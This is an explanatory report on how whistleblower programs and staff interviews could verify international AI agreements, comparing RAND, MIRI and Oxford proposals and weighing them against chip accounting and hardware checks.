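# Whistleblowers and staff interviews as ways to verify international AI agreements

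## What insiders could reveal about compliance with an AI agreement

States that agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) will want to know whether the others are complying, and one proposed way to find out is to ask the people who do the work. Suppose two rival states agree not to carry out any training run above a fixed size. In a training run, developers produce an AI model by feeding data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the run's size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A year after the agreement, officials in one state suspect that the other is carrying out a run above the limit at an undisclosed site, but they have no photographs or documents to confirm it. Several hundred people in the other state may know, from the engineers who wrote the training code to the electricians who wired the building.

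The proposals would reach these people in different ways. A whistleblower program gives insiders who choose to report violations a channel, protection and sometimes payment. In a personnel interview, inspectors use their rights under the agreement to question staff, whether or not the staff have anything to report.

### Why a hidden project is harder to rule out than a declared one is to check

Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes in detail how this might work for AI. It borrows two terms from computer security, "Verifier" for the party that checks compliance and "Prover" for the party being checked. Under a treaty between two states, each would normally be both. The Verifier may be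 a national body, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces, or an international one such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Prover may be a government or a company, and a government that signs an agreement would have to make the companies on its territory comply.

Checking starts with a declaration, the Prover's statement of its chips, data centers, models or activities. In the RAND scheme, organizations would declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for, including the training data, the code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Because proof of compliance can also expose secrets, the Verifier would use technology that lets it test the declared material without taking a copy. The scheme covers only large-scale work, which uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.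 Oversight of anything smaller would have to extend to modest computing clusters and even consumer hardware.

The IAEA checks whether a state's nuclear declaration is both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues adapt this distinction to AI. A declaration is correct if the Prover trained the declared model in the declared way. A correct declaration can still describe a forbidden training run, so the Verifier has to test for that as well. A declaration is complete if it includes every large use of the chips the Verifier knows about and every large collection of chips the Verifier doesn't know about.

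Checking correctness is a hard but bounded engineering problem. The Verifier has a model, a dataset and some code, and can repeat part of the declared training on secured chips and compare the results. It has nothing similar to examine when checking completeness. The suspicious state in the example would have to establish that no large cluster anywhere under its rival's control is doing the forbidden work, and the rival could answer every question about its declared runs truthfully and still be cheating. If an agreement required a developer to carry out a particular computation, the developer could prove compliance by showing the work, but a cap on training runs is a prohibition, so there is no work to show as proof.

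RAND's approach is to account for chips. If the Verifier knows of every large collection of chips, and legal, declared work uses nearly all their computing capacity, too little is left for a large secret run. Chips are easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI because they are fairly specialized and take up a lot of space. Electricity has many other uses, and an algorithm fits on a small drive.

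The bookkeeping has margins of error, however. At a site with 200,000 chips, for example, a measurement accurate to within 5 percent leaves the work of 10,000 chips unexplained, which is enough to count as large-scale. The bookkeeping also covers only chips whose location the Verifier knows. A Prover might put a data center underground, disguise it as another kind of facility, or spread the chips over many places.

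These gaps matter more than an average would suggest, because a rational violator chooses the route least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a verification regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance of detecting one on that route. If a Verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data center only three times in ten, the Prover builds the hidden data center, and the regime's detection rate is about three in ten. The rule doesn't cover a Prover who splits a violation between two routes. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each route at about half the overall limit.

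### Three ways to learn from people

Personnel-based verification relies on what people know and on how hard it is for a large group to collude without anyone talking. Its three routes differ in whether the insider intends to disclose anything and whether the Prover has to cooperate.

Interviews can expose a violation even when the interviewee, unlike a whistleblower, does not intend to disclose it. An inspector who asks staff about their work may notice that two accounts conflict or that an answer does not fit the declaration. Staff can agree on a false story beforehand, though they may struggle to tell it convincingly. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

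The remaining route is national intelligence work, in which a state's own agencies recruit sources, intercept communications or break into computers. The insider may be a willing informant or may not know that anyone is listening. This work needs no cooperation from the Prover, who will try to stop it. Under the RAND scheme, states do this work because they have decades of practice and because few governments would want to authorize an international agency to spy on them. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on those with strong ones. For example, a third party to a US-China agreement might trust the US and China to watch each other, since each has a strong incentive to do so. But such a country could not easily check the evidence for itself.

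It is less clear whether whistleblowing requires the suspected state's cooperation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods by the access they require. They list whistleblowers with satellite images and customs data under "national technical means", an arms control term for methods a state can use alone. They put interviews under inspections of AI developers, with document audits and possible code reviews, all of which need the suspected state's consent. Treating whistleblowing as a method a state can use alone makes some sense, because any government can offer money, protection and a secure channel to foreign engineers, contractors or people who live near a suspicious site without first asking their government.

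Yet the same paper concedes that a determined state could physically or digitally prevent its employees from making contact, and suggests regular in-person conversations with staff as a remedy. A state would need a rival's permission to hold such conversations on the rival's territory, so whistleblowing would no longer fit the category the paper put it in. The paper credits the idea to Mauricio Baker. In the RAND paper a year later, Baker and colleagues treat both whistleblower programs and interviews as cooperative arrangements to which the Prover consents. They accept that a state could run a whistleblower program without that consent, but it would lose the features they think important for success, above all the regular meetings.

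"Whistleblowing" covers two things in this literature: an offer across a border to anyone who manages to get a message out, and a treaty right to interview the other side's staff. A suspicious state can make the offer at any time, but it has the right only if its diplomats negotiated one before the suspicion arose. Interviews also depend on the other state's consent, though this is less of a weakness if the agreement lets the Verifier treat a Prover's refusal to admit interviewers as a breach. Nuclear inspectors already work with a similar presumption.

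### Who would know

The number of people who could reveal a violation depends on the type of violation. The table condenses Baker and colleagues' list of employees who would have relevant information.

| Violation | People who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| False or non-compliant declaration of a large training run or deployment | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; executives and officials who discuss, order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat the hardware checks, if there are any |
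| Undeclared use of chips in a known data center | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on legal work that someone has altered to hide it; executives and officials; specialists who defeat the hardware checks; staff who manage or oversee the computing cluster |
| Hidden data center | Researchers and engineers, as above; executives and officials; people who divert chips or defeat other checks; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; designers and installers of the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

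The fewest insiders would know about a false declaration. If a developer misstates what data went into a model, the people who assembled the data will know, and perhaps few others. If a developer secretly uses a known data center, the staff who run the machines will know too. Knowledge of a hidden data center would extend to entire trades and supply chains, most of them outside the AI company. Sensors help least with this violation, because a sensor measures only the chips it is connected to. Insiders are worth taking seriously as a source because their knowledge is most widespread where it is hardest to establish that nothing has been left out.

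An electrician may know that a building draws an enormous amount of power without knowing which model the chips inside are training, or whether they are training one at all. That can be enough to expose a hidden data center, because leaving a large site out of the declaration is itself the violation. A contractor could expose the site just by truthfully saying where he had worked, perhaps without realizing that anything was wrong. A false declaration is harder to expose, because the insider has to understand the work and also know what the employer told the Verifier. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees see the parts of a declaration that concern their own work.

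A Prover can limit what insiders could reveal by compartmentalizing the work, so that each person knows only a part and few know the whole. The RAND paper does not claim to have an answer to this. It acknowledges that enough compartmentalization and loyalty might produce a project in which every accomplice is willing to lie.

Few specialists could defeat hardware checks, so a Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware, all of whom know each other. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. Each figure is one expert's guess and probably excludes people who do such work inside an intelligence service.

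For the size of the AI workforce itself there are somewhat firmer numbers, though they are now history. Baker and colleagues counted the names that three developers credited in the papers describing their models:

| Model | Developer | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers did not define "contributor" in the same way, so the differences between the rows mean little. The lists also undercount the people who might notice a hidden data center. OpenAI's figures exclude the Microsoft staff who supported GPT-4's computing infrastructure, and all three lists probably omit the workers who built and maintained the data centers, suppliers' employees, and other staff at the developers, such as product teams.

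Published contributor counts may be far higher than the number of people who would have to know about a secret training run. A company launching a flagship product has reason to credit everyone who helped, while a state hiding a run has reason to involve as few people as possible and to vet and watch them. The 85 core contributors to GPT-4 may therefore be a better guide than the full list of 287, though a secret run could need fewer than 85. RAND researchers also warned in 2025 that automation could reduce the number of people AI work requires, although they expected organizational leaders, data center crews and human overseers of deployed systems to remain. They do not expect personnel-based methods to be robust for activities that need only a few people, such as running a finished model on a small scale.

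### AI agreements in late 2026

The agreement in the opening example is still hypothetical. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions any means of verification, including whistleblowers or interviews. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is a voluntary pledge by six US companies, not an international agreement. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes internal controls, outside auditors and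 board oversight, but no provision for whistleblowers or staff interviews.

Researchers disagree about how much a future agreement could rely on insiders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing and interviews as verification methods in their own right, which states could have ready sooner than new hardware. A report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, predicts that these methods would fail where the stakes are highest and gives priority to hardware.

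## The case for making insiders a verification method in their own right

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024 by two MIRI researchers (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), assesses dozens of possible checks on an AI agreement. They rated the feasibility of each and estimated how long a government would need to design and implement it. They rated whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible and estimated that each would take less than a year. One of the more promising hardware ideas, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors what an AI chip is doing, received a medium feasibility rating and an estimate of two to five years.

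A "high" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technological obstacle. It is not an estimate of how many violations a program would catch. The timings also assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks, which favors whistleblower programs in particular because their main obstacles are political. Scher and Thiergart call the estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. They say both methods are likely to be effective, but they base this on precedent, not on any measure of how often insiders come forward.

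Insiders have another advantage besides speed. Technical checks usually test a narrow claim, such as how many operations a group of chips performed. Scher and Thiergart value insiders for verifying commitments worded too loosely to test that way. For example, an agreement might require developers to address any serious danger their tests uncover before they release a model. If managers overruled the safety team, an engineer who was in the meeting would know, but a power meter could not detect it.

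Scher and Thiergart ask for asylum guarantees for whistleblowers and for reporting channels that still work under intense state surveillance. They do not describe how an engineer whose phone, computer and office are all monitored would reach such a channel. They want interviews held in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report keeps whistleblower programs in the main text and mentions interviews only in a footnote.

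### One employee's visit

Baker and colleagues describe a channel in much more detail. Privacy tools such as virtual private networks and the anonymizing network Tor protect a message as it crosses the internet, but they do not help someone typing in front of a camera or on a computer the government has tampered with. The RAND program therefore relies on visits to a building that the Verifier physically secures, perhaps an office near the Prover's.

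An engineer who prepares training data for an AI developer in the Prover state might know that the company left a dataset out of its declaration. She would not have to ask to visit the building, because the agreement requires the Prover to send relevant employees there at regular intervals. If visits were voluntary, her employer could refuse permission, and the request alone would suggest that she had something to report.

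The Prover might leave a potential whistleblower off the list or send a more reliable colleague in her place. To guard against this, the Verifier can compare the list with publications and social media, test whether each visitor knows what a person in that job should know, and check that the number of names is normal for the work. Members of a doctored group could also report the deception. Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS, which each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would mostly limit visits to the most relevant staff, which would somewhat reduce coverage. Employees who aren't closely watched could still report through Tor.

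In the building, the engineer uses a personal computer that the Prover has loaded with declarations about her work, such as training code or a record of each project's computing use. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see her screen or keyboard. The Verifier knows that she has read the declaration, and the Prover knows that the Verifier has not. Her employer also has a harder time intimidating her because it cannot see what she is looking at.

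The Verifier then takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The Verifier checks that this hash matches the hash of the declaration the Prover submitted elsewhere. Without this check, the Prover could show its staff a truthful version and give the Verifier a false one.

Next she talks privately with the Verifier's staff. The two sides have agreed beforehand which questions the staff may ask and what she may disclose. She may say that the declaration omits a dataset and suggest where to look, but she may not hand over the data, the code or the model. These limits stop the program from being used for industrial espionage. Any question outside the agreed list is a breach, so employees can tell their employer if the Verifier presses them for trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think a Prover could accept such a program as legitimate,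 unlike spying.

The whistleblower's visit lasts as long as everyone else's, so a guard timing the visits can't tell that she spoke. But the information she gave may still identify her. If only four people knew about the missing dataset and inspectors ask for it the following week, her employer has four suspects. The Verifier could wait before acting, but then the violation could continue for longer.

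Her word alone might not settle the matter. When evidence is inconclusive, Baker and colleagues would have the Verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious area more closely, for example by interviewing more people and inspecting more chips. After that, it could ask to read the Prover's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.

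### Questioning people who do not mean to disclose

Suppose the engineer is loyal and has memorized the official account. She won't report anything, but an interviewer may notice that she says a project started two months later than her manager says it did, or that she can't describe a dataset she supposedly prepared. Interviewers therefore learn more by asking several people separately about the same facts, whereas a whistleblower program can succeed with one willing person.

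Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow, agreed scope, much like the questions for whistleblowers, to protect the Prover's secrets. This restriction probably harms interviews more than whistleblowing. Predictable questions give a whistleblower the chance she needs to report what she knows, but they also let a liar rehearse. Interviewers would want to follow up on odd answers, but the more freely they can do so, the more secrets an honest employee may reveal.

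States would also have to agree on who conducts the interviews. A Prover may think an international body less likely than a rival's officials to steal its secrets. But such a body could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence a major power could use to check the answers. One compromise in the RAND paper is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers.

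### Whistleblower clauses in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full draft treaty with protections for insiders. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips, and outlaw research that hastens superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Article X protects anyone who in good faith provides credible information about a violation, including employees, suppliers and public officials. It also covers their relatives and close associates, whom a government might otherwise punish in the whistleblower's place.

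The parties would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment, travel restrictions and other retaliation. No employer could use a nondisclosure agreement to block a protected report. Mistreating whistleblowers or revealing their identities without authorization would violate the treaty. The parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue them travel documents and coordinate their safe passage.

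In their notes, Scher and colleagues present this as fixing a gap in the nuclear inspection system, which does not explicitly protect an informant whose own government retaliates. They warn that the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment or supplement before AI whistleblowing clearly qualifies a person for asylum. They cite as precedents a 1949 US law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They hope that people inside a secret project will fear superintelligence, and that protection will make them more likely to report the project. They consider whistleblowers a useful addition where foreign intelligence services may see little, such as inside military facilities.

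These clauses are weak because they rely on the government with the most reason to break them. A state secretly violating the treaty would have to let its accuser leave the country. Article X provides for confidential reporting channels but not for the regular visits in the RAND program, so the insider has to make contact.

An insider's report might also not lead to an inspection. The draft allows challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But each one needs consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself.

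### Paying for tips

Protection makes speaking up less risky, and payment adds a reason to do it. The usual model for payment is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Baker and colleagues report that the SEC awarded $600 million in 2023, which at those rates implies at least $2 billion in penalties.

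Paying whistleblowers can also attract false accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the Verifier can independently confirm an allegation. This should work well for a hidden data center, because inspectors can visit the site. It would work badly for the loosely worded commitments that Scher and Thiergart want insiders to help check. If the only evidence that managers overruled a safety team is one engineer's memory of a meeting, she may not be paid even if she is right, because the Verifier can't confirm her account.

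The SEC formula also works only when there is a fine to share. US senators have applied it to AI hardware in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill against smuggling advanced chips to China and other adversaries. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), the Commerce Department could give 10 to 30 percent of a fine to the person whose information led to it. Foreigners would be eligible, so a warehouse clerk abroad who noticed a suspicious shipment could claim a reward. The clerk could report anonymously, though the department might require a name before paying. The reward would be a share of what the department collects, so the clerk would get nothing if the smuggler never paid the fine.

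A state that breaks an AI treaty may not face a fine. The remedies in MIRI's draft include extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against the project. None of these raises money that could be shared with whistleblowers. Negotiators who wanted to reward them would need a separate fund and a separate way to set the amounts, perhaps a fixed sum for each type of confirmed violation. An insider would then at least know in advance how much she would receive for risking exile.

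Paying whistleblowers also raises a political objection. Scher and colleagues did not include payments in Article X, and their notes warn that compensation could look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries. A fund that all parties pay into might soften that objection, since the money would no longer come only from a rival.

### When there are few chips to count

Accounting for chips helps less when a forbidden activity needs very few of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could verify a ban on research into better AI methods, as opposed to a limit on training runs. It cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably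 find every group of chips that small. MIRI's draft treaty would leave such groups unmonitored, because its threshold is the equivalent of 16 H100s.

The researchers are easier to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 5,000 at top AI companies, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant to the most advanced AI development. Interviewing several thousand people is a large task but not an absurd one. Under Scher's proposal, interviewers would try to find out whether researchers with the relevant expertise had done any banned work since the ban took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

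The draft treaty and Scher's paper would allow the researcher's home state to oversee the interview, to guard against misconduct. This is hard to reconcile with the privacy that Scher and Thiergart asked for in 2024. A researcher interviewed in front of an official from her own government may still contradict a colleague by accident, but she is unlikely to volunteer anything. States that accept supervised interviews would still need a private channel for whistleblowers.

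Scher also ranks interviews below other methods. The paper lists eight measures against covert projects in rough order of priority, based on an informal judgment of costs and benefits. Whistleblowers come first, then two forms of intelligence gathering, then interviews. Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, but says only that interviews would be straightforward to implement.

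Automation could replace insiders early. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A Prover could remove that training, but the people who removed it could report having done so.

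### What governments had set up by late 2026

Existing laws and channels give partial evidence on whether insider programs could start soon. The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, and legal protection against retaliation was due to cover its users from August 2, 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. In summer 2025, California's SB 53 proposed to protect employees who speak up about risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The governor signed the bill that September. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act passed the US Senate in May 2026 and was pending in the House that June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

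The administrative part does look quick, since the chip bill would give the Commerce Department 120 days from enactment to launch the reward program and a secure reporting portal. The politics are slower. The sponsors first introduced the bill in April 2025, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes Senate* (2026), and it took 13 months to pass one chamber, even though no senator opposed it in the end. In the EU, people could submit reports about nine months before the law was due to protect them from retaliation. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under a year is plausible for building a program, but it leaves out the time governments need to agree on one.

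These measures also differ from treaty verification because they help a government enforce its own laws against companies and smugglers. An engineer who knows that her own government is running a forbidden project needs someone outside that government to tell. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU channel is for people with a professional connection to AI providers, who can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. But the channel handles breaches of the EU's AI Act, not of an agreement between rival states. The chip bill reaches further across borders because it invites foreigners to report to the US government, but it would not help get a closely watched engineer into a secure room.

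A treaty body would also have to work faster, because some large training runs would be over before the deadlines set by the EU channel and the chip bill. Users of the EU channel can expect feedback on follow-up measures within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The chip bill would give the Commerce Department 60 days to decide whether a report is credible.

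## The case for relying on hardware first, and how the two methods combine

A fast, well-protected reporting channel doesn't help if the people who know about a violation never reach it, or reach it and stay silent. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, July 2025) that a treaty could depend on insiders. They accept that interviews and whistleblower programs can be useful where the stakes are low or the work is open, as in academic research in open societies. They assume whistleblowing would not work for militaries or secret government projects, and they build their main proposals around chips and data centers.

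This is a working assumption more than a finding. It follows a short appendix that refers readers to the RAND paper, then forthcoming, for details. Harack and colleagues also wanted methods that would work under pessimistic conditions, including treaties that cover secret military and intelligence work. An agreement that covered only commercial developers would be easier to verify.

The Oxford and pro-insider camps overlap. The 27 Oxford authors include Aaron Scher of MIRI and Miles Brundage, a coauthor of the RAND paper. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Scher therefore did not necessarily change his mind when, in 2026, he ranked whistleblowers first among measures against covert projects.

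### What the Prover controls

The state under suspicion employs the potential witnesses, or has power over the company that does. It chooses who joins a secret project, so it can pick people with a record of loyalty. It can keep them away from interviewers and instead send colleagues who can truthfully say they know nothing about the project. A treaty could oblige staff to tell the truth, but Harack and colleagues see little reason to believe they would.

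The state can also threaten employees or their families in private. It may not need to be able to identify a whistleblower if staff believe that it can, or that it would punish everyone who had the chance to talk. An honest government has no good way to prove that it made no such threats, because a government could hand over its complete rules for managing staff and still apply loyalty tests that the rules don't mention.

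Vetting and intimidating a whole workforce to hide a violation takes effort. A state with little to gain from the violation is unlikely to do it, but one that expects a decisive military advantage might.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

Information that proves compliance may also expose secrets the Prover wants to keep. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to examine nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's vulnerabilities. Harack and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including trade secrets.

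The tradeoff gets worse as the information becomes more sensitive and as the Verifier learns more beyond what it needs to judge compliance. It disappears if the Verifier's spies already know everything a check might reveal.

Interviews can leak sensitive information. A researcher who explains why a training run needed so few chips may give away the method that made it efficient. Harack and colleagues call interviews a blunt instrument and predict that, when the stakes are high, states would never agree to interviews broad enough to be reliable. They worry less about inspectors walking through a data center, who would see little beyond the layout, equipment and cabling they came to check.

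### One bit from each visitor

Insiders might be useful even if they disclose very little. Harack and colleagues consider a whistleblower program in which each visitor to a secure, neutral site passes on a single bit of information. The bit has two possible values, which could stand for "I know of a violation" and "I don't." The site pools all the bits before it releases a result to both the Verifier and the Prover.

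Suppose 200 employees visit and three of them report a violation. If the site releases only the total, both governments learn the number three and nothing more, so the Prover knows exactly what the Verifier has learned. A total between 0 and 200 carries less than eight bits of information, while the weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so nobody could use the scheme to steal a model. The whistleblowers also have much better cover among 200 visitors than the engineer in the RAND example, whose tip about a missing dataset pointed to four people.

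But the Verifier now has very little to act on. It doesn't know which rule the Prover may have broken or where to send inspectors. It can't tell three witnesses from three people with a grudge or a misunderstanding. It could wait for at least five reports before acting, which would filter out some false alarms, but then it would ignore a lone employee who was telling the truth. The Prover learns that somebody talked and could punish the whole group.

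The scheme also does nothing about pressure the Prover applies before the visit. If the people who know are absent, loyal or frightened, the total will be zero, just as it would be in a state that was keeping the agreement.

Harack and colleagues mention a variant in which large groups use a digital system over many days, and the system produces anonymized data only at the end. A whistleblower could use this to describe a site or a project, but the more she describes, the more easily her employer can identify her.

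### How far the RAND safeguards answer these objections

Baker and colleagues accept more risk of exposure in return for more useful reports. Under their proposal, a whistleblower can explain what is wrong and where to look, within agreed limits. Those limits largely address the worry about secrets, at least for companies. They work less well for an intelligence agency, because the list of employees due to visit the Verifier might itself be secret. Harack and colleagues warn that even the location of someone's home or workplace may be sensitive.

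Checking the list can also help catch a company that leaves out a well-known engineer, but it would probably miss a project whose staff have no public record and work for an agency that does not acknowledge them. Builders and suppliers might still notice a hidden data center, so this objection is strongest for violations that leave few traces outside the project team.

Loyalty is harder to deal with. Besides rewards and asylum, Baker and colleagues suggest training, hiring practices and public statements by leaders that whistleblowing is legitimate. Scher proposes that world leaders declare joining a covert AI project a serious offense, even if a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order could help when officials break rules their leaders want followed. If the leaders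 themselves ordered the violation, they could make the declaration in public and privately tell the project team to ignore it.

Threats also remain a problem. The RAND safeguards make it harder to identify a whistleblower, but while she talks to the Verifier, her relatives may still be in her home country, where the government could threaten them. The Oxford appendix and MIRI's draft treaty both propose refuge abroad for her family, but this again depends on the violating government letting them leave.

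The objections about hidden staff, loyalty and threats therefore still stand, and they are most serious for the military and secret projects that worry Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues do not really deny this, and they rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs and interviews as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how well they keep quiet. The two groups disagree about how much weight to put on an uncertain method. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work as three of six possible verification layers, each a set of mechanisms meant to give assurance largely independently of the others. Harack and colleagues would use personnel-based methods alongside other checks but would not make an agreement depend on them.

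### Why chips are easier to account for than people

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture. Governments could therefore record chips as they leave the factory and keep a register of who owns them. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors might identify individual chips by applying adhesive glitter and photographing it, since the random pattern is hard to copy. A chip fully occupied with declared work also has no capacity left for a secret task.

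People are much harder to track than AI chips. An engineer can work on a legal project during the day and advise a secret one at night. She can teach what she knows to ten colleagues without leaving a record, and universities train new engineers every year. A Verifier could account for everyone on a list and still not know whether the list was complete. Baker and colleagues rate AI staff as less specialized than AI chips and as having a smaller physical footprint.

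The opposite may be true for the small research projects that concern Scher, but finding a researcher still does not reveal what she works on.

Counting chips has the same limitation, because a count does not show what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues propose a way to find out. As the Prover's chips run, security features in the chips or separate devices on the network would produce cryptographic fingerprints of the data and code. Later, the Prover would bring the data and code to a neutral data center that both sides had inspected. Computers there would confirm that the fingerprints match, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result, so neither government would see the other's secrets. An interview can't offer the same protection, because the interviewer will remember what was said.

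Hardware checks can also miss things. A modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to check them all without destroying the chip. Testing a few dozen samples would not prove that the rest are identical. Harack and colleagues therefore see promise in separate monitoring devices that are simple enough for both sides to inspect or build together. They also admit that it is not yet clear whether anyone can make the neutral data center secure enough.

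### The years before the hardware is ready

In a chart of possible agreements, Harack and colleagues mark rules on data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Five years is the chart's time horizon, but they estimate that a crash program at a small number of key data centers would take about one year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These periods start when governments commit themselves, which they have not yet done.

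Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about hardware, and expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Existing security features in chips may be hackable. Network taps that capture all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in a data center. Power meters and other sensors are easier to add, but their readings are imprecise, and close monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in total. Funding was small when they wrote. They found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant devices, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms after an announcement in 2025.

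*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) describes verification mechanisms of varying maturity and calls for more research and testing before states settle on practical arrangements.

States that wanted an agreement sooner would have some checks besides insiders. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. A Verifier could then keep track of the known chips, but not tell whether they were training a forbidden model. To find that out, it would depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviewees and its intelligence agencies' sources. Insiders therefore matter most before better hardware is available. Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up personnel-based schemes comparatively quickly, and that these could be politically useful even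 on their own.

These programs can be set up quickly, but that does not make them harder to evade. An early agreement that covered military AI would have to rely on insiders in the setting where Harack and colleagues trust them least. Baker and colleagues list no research problems for these programs in their table of open challenges, but they attribute the omission to how they filtered the list and to the unclassified nature of their work, so it does not show that the programs are ready.

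### How each method helps the other

A state that wants to defeat hardware checks needs people to find a weakness in the chips, tamper with them in the data center, or slip an altered design into the factory. A hardware manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design, because such changes need several layers of approval, leave a paper trail, and go through physical testing. Any of these people could report the tampering, even if they knew nothing about the AI model it was meant to hide. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect people who report evasion of verification as well as those who report forbidden training.

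Hiding a data center also involves people who could report it. A Prover might build one underwater to avoid detection by satellites, but few companies have experience building underwater data centers, and their employees might talk. It could build underground, probably at greater cost and with more accomplices than an ordinary site. Insiders could help even where chip monitoring fails completely. If developers learned to train large models across thousands of consumer devices, checks on specialized AI chips would not detect the training, but a network of that size would probably involve many people who could report it.

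Hardware can make insiders more useful in return. An employee who sees her employer's declaration has a specific claim to compare with what she knows. Computer records could also help against a Prover that hides a project from the people it sends to the Verifier. Harack and colleagues suggest that strict controls on digital systems could show which employees saw which information and when. The Verifier might then use these records, rather than a list the Prover drew up, to choose whom to question. A team working outside the monitored systems would not appear in the records.

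Hardware can also protect a whistleblower after she has spoken. If her tip leads inspectors to a particular group of chips, measurements may confirm the violation without anyone relying on her word. And if the Verifier already carries out random inspections, it could disguise a visit based on her tip as one of them.

### How much a second layer adds

The benefit of using both methods depends on whether they miss the same violations. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose hardware checks miss 20 percent of violations and insiders miss 50 percent. If the failures are independent, insiders will miss half of the violations that get past the hardware, so 10 percent of all violations will go undetected (0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10).

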